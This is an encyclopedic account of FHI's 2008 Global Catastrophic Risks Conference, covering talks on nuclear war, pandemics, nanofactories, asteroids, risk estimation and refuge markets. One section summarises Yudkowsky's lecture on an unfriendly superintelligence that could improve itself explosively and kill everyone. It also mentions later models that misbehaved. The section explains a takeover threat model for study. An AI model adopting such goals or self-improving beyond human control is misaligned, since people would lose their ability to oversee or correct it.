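# The July 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford

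## Who organised the conference, and how it was set up

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research institute at the University of Oxford, hosted the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference at the Saïd Business School in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The conference covered disasters that could kill millions of people or end the human species. The speakers included astronomers, a particle physicist, a virologist, specialists in nuclear weapons, an insurance expert and several writers on technologies that did not yet exist. On the conference website, the institute said its purpose was to "advance knowledge and increase academic interest in this neglected area". Scholars had already studied nuclear war and asteroids extensively, but few had studied such dangers together.

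### FHI in 2008

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, at first for a three-year term. The futurist and philanthropist James Martin provided the initial funding through the interdisciplinary Oxford school then named after him. The money was limited, and Sandberg, who joined FHI in 2006, counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in these early years in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills.

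Much of that work concerned human enhancement, the use of drugs or technology to raise human abilities above their normal level. The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of improving memory and thought. A second interest, in catastrophic risk, developed gradually alongside a third, in how to reason about very uncertain matters. By the time of the conference, catastrophic risk was one of the institute's four linked research programmes. The conference was a large undertaking for a group of this size, and it fell outside the field that brought in most of the group's funding.

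Bostrom was interested in the subject before the institute was founded. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that fast technological progress might be bringing humanity to a critical phase, with new dangers from nanotechnology and machine intelligence as well as the familiar one of nuclear war.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

The conference took its vocabulary from a book of the same name, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), which used the term loosely for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Bostrom and Ćirković saw no need yet for a precise cut-off, so they fixed only a lower and an upper point and left the definition vague between them. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some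 region of the world escaped unharmed. The Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic and both world wars were global catastrophes even by the higher threshold.

An existential risk, the most severe kind, threatens to extinguish intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically compared with what would otherwise have been possible. A permanent worldwide tyranny could meet the second condition without killing everyone. Bostrom and Ćirković singled out existential risks because humanity cannot recover from such a disaster, and so cannot learn to manage these risks by trial and error. They conceded that how much worse an existential disaster would be than other global disasters depends on how much weight the lives of possible future people should carry, which is disputed in ethics.

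Their definition also included dangers that may not exist. They thought the true risk of a particle accelerator destroying the world was probably zero. But a person who cannot be certain of that still faces a subjective risk, just as it can be rational to stay out of a cave that might hold a lion, even if the cave is empty. The programme therefore included a lecture on high-energy physics as well as one on nuclear war.

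The editors themselves asked whether such a mixed collection of risks formed a single subject, or whether their book was as ill-conceived as a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They gave several reasons for studying the risks together. A large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would each throw soot and other fine particles into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, so research on the aftermath of one is relevant to the others. Many disasters would also do much of their harm indirectly, through the breakdown of social order. Research on different risks faces shared problems of method, such as the biases that distort people's judgement of any rare danger. Finally, the editors argued that attention and money are scarce, and that people who look at one danger at a time may focus on whichever is in fashion, or adopt a precaution against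 it that makes another danger worse.

These arguments are not equally strong. The soot connects three of the dangers but has no bearing on an engineered virus or a hostile machine. The argument from priorities needs no common cause, because anyone dividing a limited budget among unlike threats has to compare them. This was the argument that persuaded Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, written for the journal *Risk Analysis*. Baum allowed that breadth might reduce quality and found some chapters clearly more authoritative than others, but held that only studying the dangers together could show which were most pressing.

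### The organisers, the book and the audience

Bostrom organised the conference with Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade and his co-editor on the book. They had the idea for the book in 2004, while Ćirković was staying in Oxford and before FHI existed. Oxford University Press published it on 3 July 2008, and FHI launched it with a wine reception on the first evening of the conference. According to Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, the meeting was meant to bring together some of the book's contributors. James Hughes, a bioethicist, and Peter Taylor each lectured on the topic of his own chapter, which in Taylor's case was insurance.

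The lectures only partly followed the book, which had 25 authors and 22 chapters. Super-eruptions and totalitarian government each had a chapter but no lecture. Biodiversity, which Baum considered the book's most glaring omission, was the subject of a lecture by the biologist Christopher Wills and a good part of the keynote. The two projects shared an ambition to build an interdisciplinary community of experts and laypeople who understood these risks. Bostrom and Ćirković wrote that such a community would improve the odds of finding good solutions, and a conference was an obvious way to start one.

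A second Oxford body, the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, co-sponsored the event, as Ronald Bailey reported in *TEOTWAWKI!*, his preview for the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. The institute's director, the social scientist Steve Rayner, gave one of the lectures, and the keynote speaker ran one of its programmes.

The lectures ran one after another in one theatre, so an asteroid specialist who stayed for the whole programme would also hear about insurance and influenza. Members of the public could register. Students paid £40, according to the registration page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008). The fee covered the lectures, refreshments and two buffet lunches. Delegates could take a room at Wadham College and add a candlelit dinner and an evening of punting on the Cherwell.

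No attendance figure or budget for the conference appears to survive. Bailey described the audience on the first evening as "small, and rather dapper". FHI gave participants a questionnaire about the risks, but *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results without the number of respondents. Bailey disclosed that FHI had paid his travel costs and said it had placed no conditions on his reporting.

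### The opening evening

According to Bailey's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* in Reason, Bostrom began with the good news that no existential catastrophe had happened: "Not one. Yet." He then said that 99.9 per cent of other species are extinct. Humanity's ancestors may have come close to extinction too. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano 73,000 years ago perhaps left fewer than 500 fertile women alive, though some researchers dispute this.

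Ćirković's chapter in the book dealt with what he called observation selection effects. People can only look back on a past without a human extinction, since otherwise nobody would be there to look. The absence of such an extinction is therefore weaker evidence that the danger was small than it seems.

Bostrom defended the breadth of the conference with the arguments from the book. He then said that people were safer than ever from small and medium-sized threats, with life expectancy up from 18 years in the Bronze Age to 64. He also urged the audience not to let future dangers hide present ones, since infectious diseases were killing 15 million people a year and cardiovascular diseases 18 million. On the number of deaths alone, cardiovascular diseases pass the upper threshold in the editors' definition every year, and the editors' chart of risks includes ageing, with a question mark. The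 conference mostly kept to sudden or novel dangers, but the definition did not require it.

Bostrom said the largest risks all came from human activity. Bailey lists nuclear war, plagues made with biotechnology, and arms races in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The worst were probably decades away, which left time to study them and prepare. Bostrom took a similar view in Times Higher Education's *Beyond the gloom and doom* (2008), where he rejected neglect and despondency and called for the most cost-effective steps to make the world safer.

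Sir Crispin Tickell, a retired diplomat, gave the keynote lecture, "Humans: Past, Present and Future". He had represented Britain at the United Nations from 1987 to 1990 and now directed the Policy Foresight Programme at the James Martin Institute. His lecture described humans as latecomers whose effect on the planet had grown enormously in the last 250 years. According to the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he planned to cover population growth, degraded land, water shortages, climate change, species loss and the gap between rich and poor. He thought technology could save or destroy humanity, depending on how people governed it. He also thought most of the problems could be solved, but only if governments radically changed their thinking about international affairs.

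According to Bailey, Tickell also imagined looking back from the year 2100, when the population would have fallen to 2.5 billion and people would live in more dispersed communities with local farming and decentralised energy. Bailey remarked that this sounded a lot like 1950. He had better arguments against two of Tickell's specific claims. Tickell expected wars over water, but Aaron Wolf, a specialist in water conflicts at Oregon State University, had found that countries which share rivers usually cooperate. Martin Jenkins of the United Nations Environment Programme had argued that even the direst forecasts of species loss would not in themselves threaten human survival. Jenkins's argument counts against calling biodiversity loss an existential risk, but it doesn't rule out a global catastrophe, which requires far less than extinction.

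That evening, Tickell spoke about pressures that were already visible and growing, while Bostrom was mainly concerned with weapons and inventions, some of them yet to be developed. The programme for the next three days leaned towards Bostrom's subject.

### The programme

The organisers grouped the lectures under four themes, close to the four parts of the book.

| Theme | Lectures | Speakers and subjects |
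|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 9 | Tickell: human pressure on the planet; Hanson: social collapse; Hughes: biases in thinking about doom and utopia; Wiener: why societies neglect rare disasters; Yudkowsky: rational thought about the end of the world; Taylor: insurance; Wills: ecological diversity; Rayner: why people believe prophecies of catastrophe; Mangano: fears about physics experiments |
| Nature | 6 | Dar: exploding stars and other cosmic threats; Napier: comets and asteroids; Morrison: cosmic impacts; Adams: the far future of the universe; Oxford: the influenza of 1918; Nouri: the misuse of biotechnology |
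| Hostile Acts | 2 | Potter and Ackerman: nuclear terrorism; Cirincione: nuclear war |
| Unintended Consequences | 4 | Treder and Phoenix: molecular manufacturing, or building products atom by atom; Yudkowsky: artificial intelligence; Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg: errors in calculations of risk; Frame: climate change |

The themes were only a rough guide. Ali Nouri's lecture on how small groups might make biological weapons was listed under Nature, while the book's chapter on biotechnology was grouped with hostile acts. Bostrom and Ćirković had acknowledged that their categories were only for convenience. They pointed out that an earthquake is a natural event, but the number of people it kills depends largely on where and how people have built.

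Twenty-four people gave the 21 lectures, and only Eliezer Yudkowsky gave two. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American organisation concerned with the effects of machines more intelligent than humans. His first lecture was about thinking scientifically about the end of the world. His second was the only one of the 21 mainly about artificial intelligence (AI), while four were by astronomers or on astronomical subjects.

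AI was the subject of one of the five lectures on Sunday, the final day, though Farrar's (2008) preview for CNN, *Humans and Machines Will Merge in the Future*, had used superintelligent machines as its example of what experts would discuss that day.

### Whether it was the first

Farrar also called the meeting "a first of its kind conference". Bailey reported Bostrom's more cautious view that it might be the first to consider the whole range of global catastrophic risks.

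By 2008, scientists had been meeting about threats to human survival for half a century. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, to a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and the conferences worked to reduce the role of nuclear arms in world politics. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide. Its stated purpose was to prevent "nuclear and other threats to global existence", but its emphasis, as its name suggests, was on nuclear war. Isaac Asimov had published a book-length survey of a wider range of threats in 1979, and Baum lists several more from 1996 onwards, each by a single author.

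The nearest precedent was an earlier FHI workshop. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records that Bostrom and Rafaela Hillerbrand organised a workshop on existential risk in about the autumn of 2007, with AI and biotechnology among its topics. If a workshop counts, the conference was not the first meeting to cover a range of such dangers. Bostrom's statement looks sound as a claim about public conferences, and he was right to hedge it with "might".

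## What the speakers said about each danger

The University of Oxford's online series *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008* (2008) has seven recordings. Of the lectures on weapons, disease, new technology and space, it includes only Nouri's *Biotechnology and Biosecurity* (2009) and Fred Adams's talk on the far future of the universe. The main evidence for the other lectures is the speakers' abstracts and the dispatches Ronald Bailey wrote for Reason. The abstracts describe what the speakers planned to say, while Bailey reported what struck him, and the figures in the two sources do not always match.

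### Nuclear war

Joseph Cirincione, president of the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, thought the risk of a global nuclear war was small but not zero. In his conference abstract, he counted 26,000 warheads in the world, 96 per cent of them Russian or American. Several thousand were ready to launch within 15 minutes. Bailey's closing dispatch for Reason, *The End of Humanity*, gives the Cold War peak as 65,000.

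Cirincione worried most about mistakes. In 1995 Norway launched a weather rocket, and Russian officers took it for an American missile meant to knock out their electronics before they could respond. They urged President Boris Yeltsin to strike back at once, but he refused because he thought it must be an error. Cirincione also described a hypothetical unauthorised launch by a single Russian submarine carrying 48 warheads. Bailey reports 7 million immediate American deaths in this scenario, while Cirincione's abstract gives 11 to 17 million casualties, which usually include the injured.

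A smaller war could also do worldwide harm. Cirincione estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would cause 31 million casualties on the subcontinent. Their crowded cities would feed huge fires, and smoke from as few as 100 weapons could block enough sunlight to cool the planet by half a degree to two degrees Celsius, ruin harvests and affect the climate for a decade or more. Sandberg (2008) wrote in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, a blog post summing up the week, that simulations of these effects were reviving nuclear war as a near-term concern, since famine would kill more people than the bombs. But according to Bailey, the speakers on nuclear weapons accepted that neither war nor terrorism would make humanity extinct.

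Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the conference, so the cooling estimate still rests on models. Cirincione predicted that Iran was five to ten years from a bomb, but it had no known nuclear weapon in late 2026. He also saw an opening for complete disarmament, because four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for it and both presidential candidates had endorsed it. The winner, Barack Obama, signed a treaty with Russia in 2010 that limited long-range nuclear weapons, but it expired in February 2026. The world still has about 12,000 warheads, less than half the number Cirincione counted, and no plan to eliminate them.

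### Nuclear terrorism

William Potter of the Monterey Institute of International Studies dealt with the supply of nuclear material, and Gary Ackerman of the University of Maryland with the motives of people who might want it. They concentrated on a crude home-made nuclear bomb and a stolen nuclear weapon, and left aside the less destructive possibilities of reactor sabotage and "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

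Potter thought the crude bomb was the more likely route, since states probably guard finished weapons better than the material for them. He cited an estimate by Peter Zimmerman that a team of 19 people could build one for about $6 million. The hardest part would be getting 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The world had some 1,700 tonnes of it, including 50 tonnes at civilian sites. Security was poor at some sites. In November 2007 two groups had broken into the Pelindaba nuclear site in South Africa and seized its control room, and according to Bailey the intruders suffered no lasting consequences.

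Ackerman's half of the talk was more reassuring. He said few terrorists wanted a nuclear weapon, and the only ones he knew of were jihadists. Al Qaeda had tried ten times to get nuclear material, and sellers had swindled it more than once. The smugglers police had caught were carrying very small amounts. Both men thought no government had an interest in supplying terrorists with a bomb, because investigators could trace it to its source.

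A large stock of uranium is therefore only part of the danger. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) reports that Potter, at the policy workshop the day after the conference, found it implausible that terrorists could threaten human extinction with nuclear weapons in the near term. But he added a neglected possibility that links terrorism to Cirincione's subject. Without any uranium, terrorists might trick a country's command system into registering a first strike by an enemy, and the result could be a war between states.

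Ackerman cited one expert's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. None took place by July 2018, and none has taken place since. If the risk had been constant, the estimate would imply about a 6.7 per cent chance of an attack each year, and a little under a 30 per cent chance of reaching late 2026 without one. The absence of an attack is therefore mild evidence that the estimate was too high.

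### Pandemics and engineered viruses

The virologist John Oxford looked for lessons in the influenza of 1918. He wrote in his abstract that people had ignored small outbreaks in 1916 that gave warning of a new infection. When the great wave came, scientists struggled to use masks and vaccines. He cautioned against taking SARS, a respiratory disease that quarantine had controlled, as a realistic model for the next pandemic. Influenza was much more dangerous, and he ended by asking whether the world was ready for it.

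A new influenza virus soon tested any confidence that early action could stop an outbreak. In the spring of 2009 it was already in several countries before health authorities understood what it was, and they did not contain it. It proved mild by the standards of 1918. COVID-19 was far worse, causing about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the World Health Organization's estimate, more than the 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković used as the upper point of their definition. The view at Oxford that SARS was a poor model was right, but for a different reason. The virus behind COVID-19 was a close relative of the SARS virus, but people could pass it on before they felt ill, so quarantine worked much less well.

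Ali Nouri, of Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, spoke about pandemics that people might cause on purpose. Biological weapons had once required a state programme. By 2008 scientists could make viruses from scratch, and they had rebuilt the extinct 1918 flu virus, which killed 50 million people. Other experiments had made tuberculosis more resistant to antibiotics and helped viruses evade the immune system. Small groups and even skilled individuals could now obtain these tools.

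Most experts concluded that progress in biotechnology would inevitably increase the danger. Nouri disagreed, and pointed to automation and centralisation as opportunities for safeguards. For example, if a few companies with automated plants produce most made-to-order DNA, they can compare each order with the genomes of known dangerous viruses, which would be very hard to do if every laboratory made its own. In his preview for Reason, Bailey took Nouri to be arguing that a man-made plague was becoming less likely, but Nouri's abstract is more careful, since opportunities for safeguards lower the risk only if someone takes them.

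Bostrom was gloomier at the workshop. According to Tickell, he called the risk of a biological attack moderate for the moment but expected it to grow as machines for copying DNA spread. Several large suppliers of DNA formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders, while newer benchtop machines let laboratories make their own DNA. No known attack with an engineered virus has caused mass deaths.

### Molecular manufacturing

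Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which they had started in December 2002. They spoke about the "nanofactory", a hypothetical desktop machine in which trillions of tiny devices would build almost any product from simple raw materials. They tried to disarm sceptics by opening with experts who had wrongly declared things impossible, including an Astronomer Royal who dismissed space travel as "utter bilge" in 1956. This is a weak argument, because such lists usually leave out the experts who correctly called something impossible.

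The danger they described comes from speed. Phoenix later explained the arithmetic in an interview published by GiveWell, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). A nanofactory that could copy itself in a day would become about a billion in a month, because 30 doublings multiply the starting number by 2³⁰. The first country to own one could produce new weapons at a similar pace. A rival that foresaw this might attack before the leader grew too strong, and the leader might attack to keep the rival from catching up. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that the other could retaliate. Phoenix doubted that anyone could judge this when the weapons were varied and changed quickly.

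The case for striking first is stronger if attack is easier than defence. Phoenix thought attack was easier because there are more ways to destroy things than to protect them, and at the conference he called for urgent research on the question. Treder described a path to dictatorship in which nanofactories would eliminate most jobs and the upheaval would give a charismatic leader the chance to take power. Bailey quotes him as saying, "There is a global catastrophic risk that we could all be enslaved." Each step is possible, but the outcome is less likely than any one step because all of them would have to happen.

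The speakers expected nanofactories within a couple of decades. That February, Treder (2008) had given more exact dates in *CRN at Five Years Old*, writing that the technology might arrive by 2010 to 2015 and "almost certainly will by 2020 to 2025". CRN's latest date had been 2020 when it began, so the forecast had slipped by about five years in five years of work. This should have been a warning sign, but Treder was encouraged because he thought mainstream scientists' estimates had moved from "never" to about 2030.

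No nanofactory existed by the end of 2026, but researchers had begun to develop the chemistry. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, used single molecules as tools to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. Each molecule bonds to the surface and leaves its carbon behind when the researchers pull it away. This basic step worked in 184 of 197 attempts. At four degrees above absolute zero, the team made an X out of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes the reverse operation, removing chosen silicon atoms, in structures of about ten removals.

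These results support CRN's view that people can build things by placing atoms mechanically, which many chemists had doubted. They also show that its dates were much too early. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a nanofactory would have to place them without a scientist checking each step, then make a copy of itself. Lack of money may explain some of the delay, since Phoenix put spending on the field at about $1 million a year in 2014. By then he had also changed his mind about who should develop the technology. He preferred an open community of hobbyists and academics to a secret government project, because he thought gradual progress would be less likely to start a war.

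### Artificial intelligence

In the short abstract for his lecture on AI, Yudkowsky mostly warns against overlooking intelligence because it is hard to analyse. Bailey's report gives the argument of the lecture, which began with a diagram of all possible minds where human minds were one small dot. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs could differ from each other far more than a human differs from a chimpanzee, so their builders could not count on them to want what people want.

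An AI might also run a million times faster than a brain and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It could read and rewrite its own program. Greater intelligence would help it achieve whatever goal it had, so nearly any AI would try to improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier. Yudkowsky called this an intelligence explosion and did not think anyone could prevent it, because the raw materials were ordinary computers, which nobody could control. He believed that the computers of 2008 were already powerful enough and that researchers did not know how to program them.

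People usually learn to manage a danger by surviving earlier accidents. Yudkowsky thought this would fail with superintelligent AI, since an unfriendly one would kill everyone and there would be nowhere to hide. He thought a friendly one would help with all the other risks. He insisted that money and regulation offered no easy solution, and recommended mathematical research on how to build an AI that is friendly to humans. Bailey called this recommendation "somewhat self-serving", as Yudkowsky's own institute worked on the problem.

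AI has advanced a great deal since then, but by a different route from the one he described. Companies built the systems of 2026 with vast amounts of money and computing power, and trained them largely on human writing. The systems are therefore not a random draw from all possible minds, although this training does not guarantee human motives. Governments have also tried to control the raw materials for AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022.

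Yudkowsky looks more far-sighted on self-improvement. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. This has gone on for some years and continues, but it has not produced the sudden explosion he described. His claim that there is only one chance has not been settled. Developers have learned something from correcting many models that misbehaved, but he was talking about the first AI able to overpower humanity, and experience with weaker systems may not carry over to it. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to align such a system with human wishes, by mathematics or otherwise.

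### Space and climate

David Morrison of NASA said that a survey had found 80 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, big enough to end civilisation, and none close to the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. With decades of warning, people could push a dangerous asteroid off course. Reason's *It Came From Outer Space* gives the odds that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth in 2036 as 1 in 45,000. NASA has since ruled out an impact for at least a century, and in 2022 it changed the orbit of another small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. William Napier of Cardiff University thought astronomers badly underestimated dark comets, which might give only weeks or months of warning. Arnon Dar, a physicist at the Technion in Israel, suspected that gamma-ray bursts, which are beams of radiation from exploding stars, had caused some past mass extinctions.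 The most worrying nearby star that might produce one, Eta Carinae, points away from the Earth.

Dave Frame discussed the claim that climate change might threaten human existence. He accepted that it was a substantial risk to many people in rich and poor countries, but wrote that talk of extinction lay well outside established science. Sandberg similarly came away thinking that climate change was "milder" than most of the disasters discussed, though he did not entirely rule out a radical change. He also thought it was unusually hard to coordinate against.

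### Two readings in the press

Bailey concluded that asteroids, disease and resource shortages "paled in comparison to one main menace—malicious human ingenuity". The speakers did attribute the largest dangers to human inventions, as Bostrom had on the opening evening, but the word "malicious" is harder to defend. The Russian officers of 1995 were mistaken, and Yudkowsky's unfriendly AI could come from well-meaning researchers. The organisers had listed both AI and molecular manufacturing under "Unintended Consequences".

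"The end of the world is not nigh", a report in the British magazine New Scientist that was also copied to Usenet, was more cheerful, concluding that people may never have been safer. Cirincione's abstract gives this some support. He wrote that arsenals had halved in 20 years, that fewer countries had nuclear weapons or programmes, and that the remaining missiles were a smaller threat to human survival. But he was most hopeful about diplomacy. He thought the prospects for a comprehensive solution were the best "for almost 15 years", which is compatible with thousands of warheads still being on alert. Nouri's safeguards, too, were measures that governments and companies could still choose to build.

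The magazine's conclusion is most convincing as a statement about 2008, since Bostrom thought the worst dangers were probably decades away. Sandberg agreed that overall risk had fallen but suspected that the progress that reduced it might also have raised the chance of very large disasters. He compared this to a forest where wardens put out every small fire, so dead wood builds up for a big one. He also noticed that participants' disagreements were nearly always about probabilities.

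## How the participants tried to estimate rare disasters

Many of those disagreements were hard to settle because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Some speakers calculated the odds from theory or extrapolated from smaller disasters, and FHI also asked the participants to guess.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A scientist who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion assumes that the argument behind the estimate is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines how the estimate changes without that assumption. Toby Ord, a philosopher and research associate at FHI, gave the lecture.

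Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the total chance of X is the sum of its chances in the two cases:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The upright bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given that its own argument is sound.

Ord and his co-authors gave an example with invented numbers, in which a report's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, so the chance that it fails is only one in 1,000, and even then the catastrophe has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The case where the argument holds adds just under one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it fails adds one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure,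 and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. It might change an estimate of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent, which is a negligible difference. It nearly always raises a tiny estimate, such as one in a billion, because almost any risk overlooked through a flawed argument would be larger than that.

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often arguments fail. Journals had withdrawn about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. But a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even this could understate how often arguments fail, since many flawed papers are never withdrawn, though physics may be more reliable than medicine.

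They also distinguished three sources of error. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heat. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Or someone may get a calculation wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

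They admitted that the reasoning applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on. The LHC smashes protons together at close to the speed of light. Opponents had filed two lawsuits to stop it because they feared that the collisions might make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into a different kind.

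Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, presented the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the conference. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, its main point was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, regularly strike the Earth with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Across the universe, cosmic ray collisions amount to more than 10 million LHC experiments every second, and the planets and stars still exist.

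This argument has a gap, because the debris of a cosmic-ray collision usually flies off at great speed, while a collider can produce slower debris that might stay in the Earth. Mangano and Steven Giddings had addressed this gap for black holes in a paper that Ord and his co-authors praised for its layers of defence. Several theories imply that such black holes would vanish almost at once. If they lasted, they could be dangerous at the LHC but harmless in cosmic rays only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics suggests a stable black hole could not do. If that is wrong too, either a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

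Ord and his colleagues were still not satisfied, because the safety case for an earlier American collider had proved flawed. Arnon Dar, who spoke at the conference about exploding stars, had helped to calculate that the collider's risk of making a dangerous strangelet was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole calculation had a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, which is far higher than the calculated risk. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found that the safety case had used the Earth's survival as evidence without accounting for the observation selection effects that Ćirković described in the 2008 book.

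They asked how small the remaining risk from the LHC would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good basis for such confidence. Bailey understood Ord to say that CERN should leave the machine off. The paper says the safety report should not be the final word and calls for a further study by people from several disciplines.

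Mangano objected angrily that he could claim a one in 1,000 chance of error about anything. Ord replied that the analysis was only for experiments that might threaten humanity's survival, but when Bailey asked for another example, Ord could not think of one. The paper gives a better answer. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might holding on to it, and without a plausible mechanism the two possibilities cancel out. The argument is less useful for the LHC, where the dispute was partly about which mechanisms were plausible.

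Ord was right to question the precision of the physicists' numbers. Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), and no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. But a flaw in a safety argument does not make the experiment dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the earlier safety argument and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. The important quantity is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and his co-authors admitted that nobody had much idea what that chance was, so their case for further study is stronger than any particular estimate. Ord told *Reason* that his own estimate was between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

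CERN switched on the LHC that September, and no disaster followed. This is weak evidence about who was right, because Ord also thought disaster very unlikely and nobody would have survived to report one. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the astronomer Martin Rees's view that present experiments carry no risk under the most favoured theories, but do under some alternatives.

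### Hanson's power laws and refuges

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started from disasters that had already happened. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007), the chapter behind his lecture, he noted that the sizes of many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law:

P(S > s) = k / s^α

Here S is the size of a disaster, s is any threshold, k is a constant, and α describes how quickly larger disasters become rarer. For deaths in war, published estimates put α at 0.41. A war that kills at least 2 million people is then about three-quarters as likely as one that kills at least 1 million, so expected deaths rise by about half with each doubling in size. For terrorist attacks, with an α of 1.4, they fall by about a quarter. Whenever α is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the largest events. Hanson concluded that anyone who worries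 about war should worry most about extreme wars.

Hanson started from a power law but acknowledged that researchers disputed how far it applied. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg accepted the power law for wars but thought earthquakes probably had a maximum size because each is confined to one region. Hanson's chapter gives earthquakes the same power-law exponent, α, as wars.

The step from mass death to extinction is even more uncertain, because no recorded war has killed most of humanity. Hanson extrapolated in two ways. If people differ little in their ability to survive, a strong enough disaster kills everyone, and the chance of this is about one in 1,000 each year. If they differ a lot, because some are remote, rich or healthy, a few usually survive. Hanson assumed that fewer than 100 survivors would be too few to rebuild, and in this case the annual chance of so few remaining is about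 one in 500,000. We cannot tell from past wars which assumption is right, and the choice changes the risk 500-fold. This is a good example of the model error Ord warned about. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, rated this kind of extrapolation low for rigour and for its handling of uncertainty.

Refuges make sense only if people's chances of survival differ. In that case a disaster might leave a population close to the minimum needed to recover, and a few dozen people in a mine could determine whether humanity does. Hanson wanted to include hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers in the refuges, because a hundred survivors could not run an industrial economy and would have to start again with simpler skills.

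At the conference, Hanson also proposed a market in tickets for places in a refuge. When people bet on elections or wars, the odds summarise what they know, but bets on the end of the world do not work because no winner would be left to collect. Hanson wanted something that people could trade now and that would keep its value until shortly before a disaster.

He explained the details in *Refuge Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, which he ran with Yudkowsky. The refuge would hold 40 people with survival skills, 10 technicians and 30 amateurs, and would open every six months for supplies and new residents. The organisers would auction the amateur places years ahead, along with tickets for an ordinary resort. Some tickets would be valid only if a certain event had happened, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia. The price of a resort ticket with this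 condition would rise with the chance of a break. The price of the matching refuge ticket would rise with both that chance and the chance that a disaster would follow, so comparing the two prices would show how dangerous traders thought a break would be. Tickets that depended on a government policy could show whether traders expected it to help.

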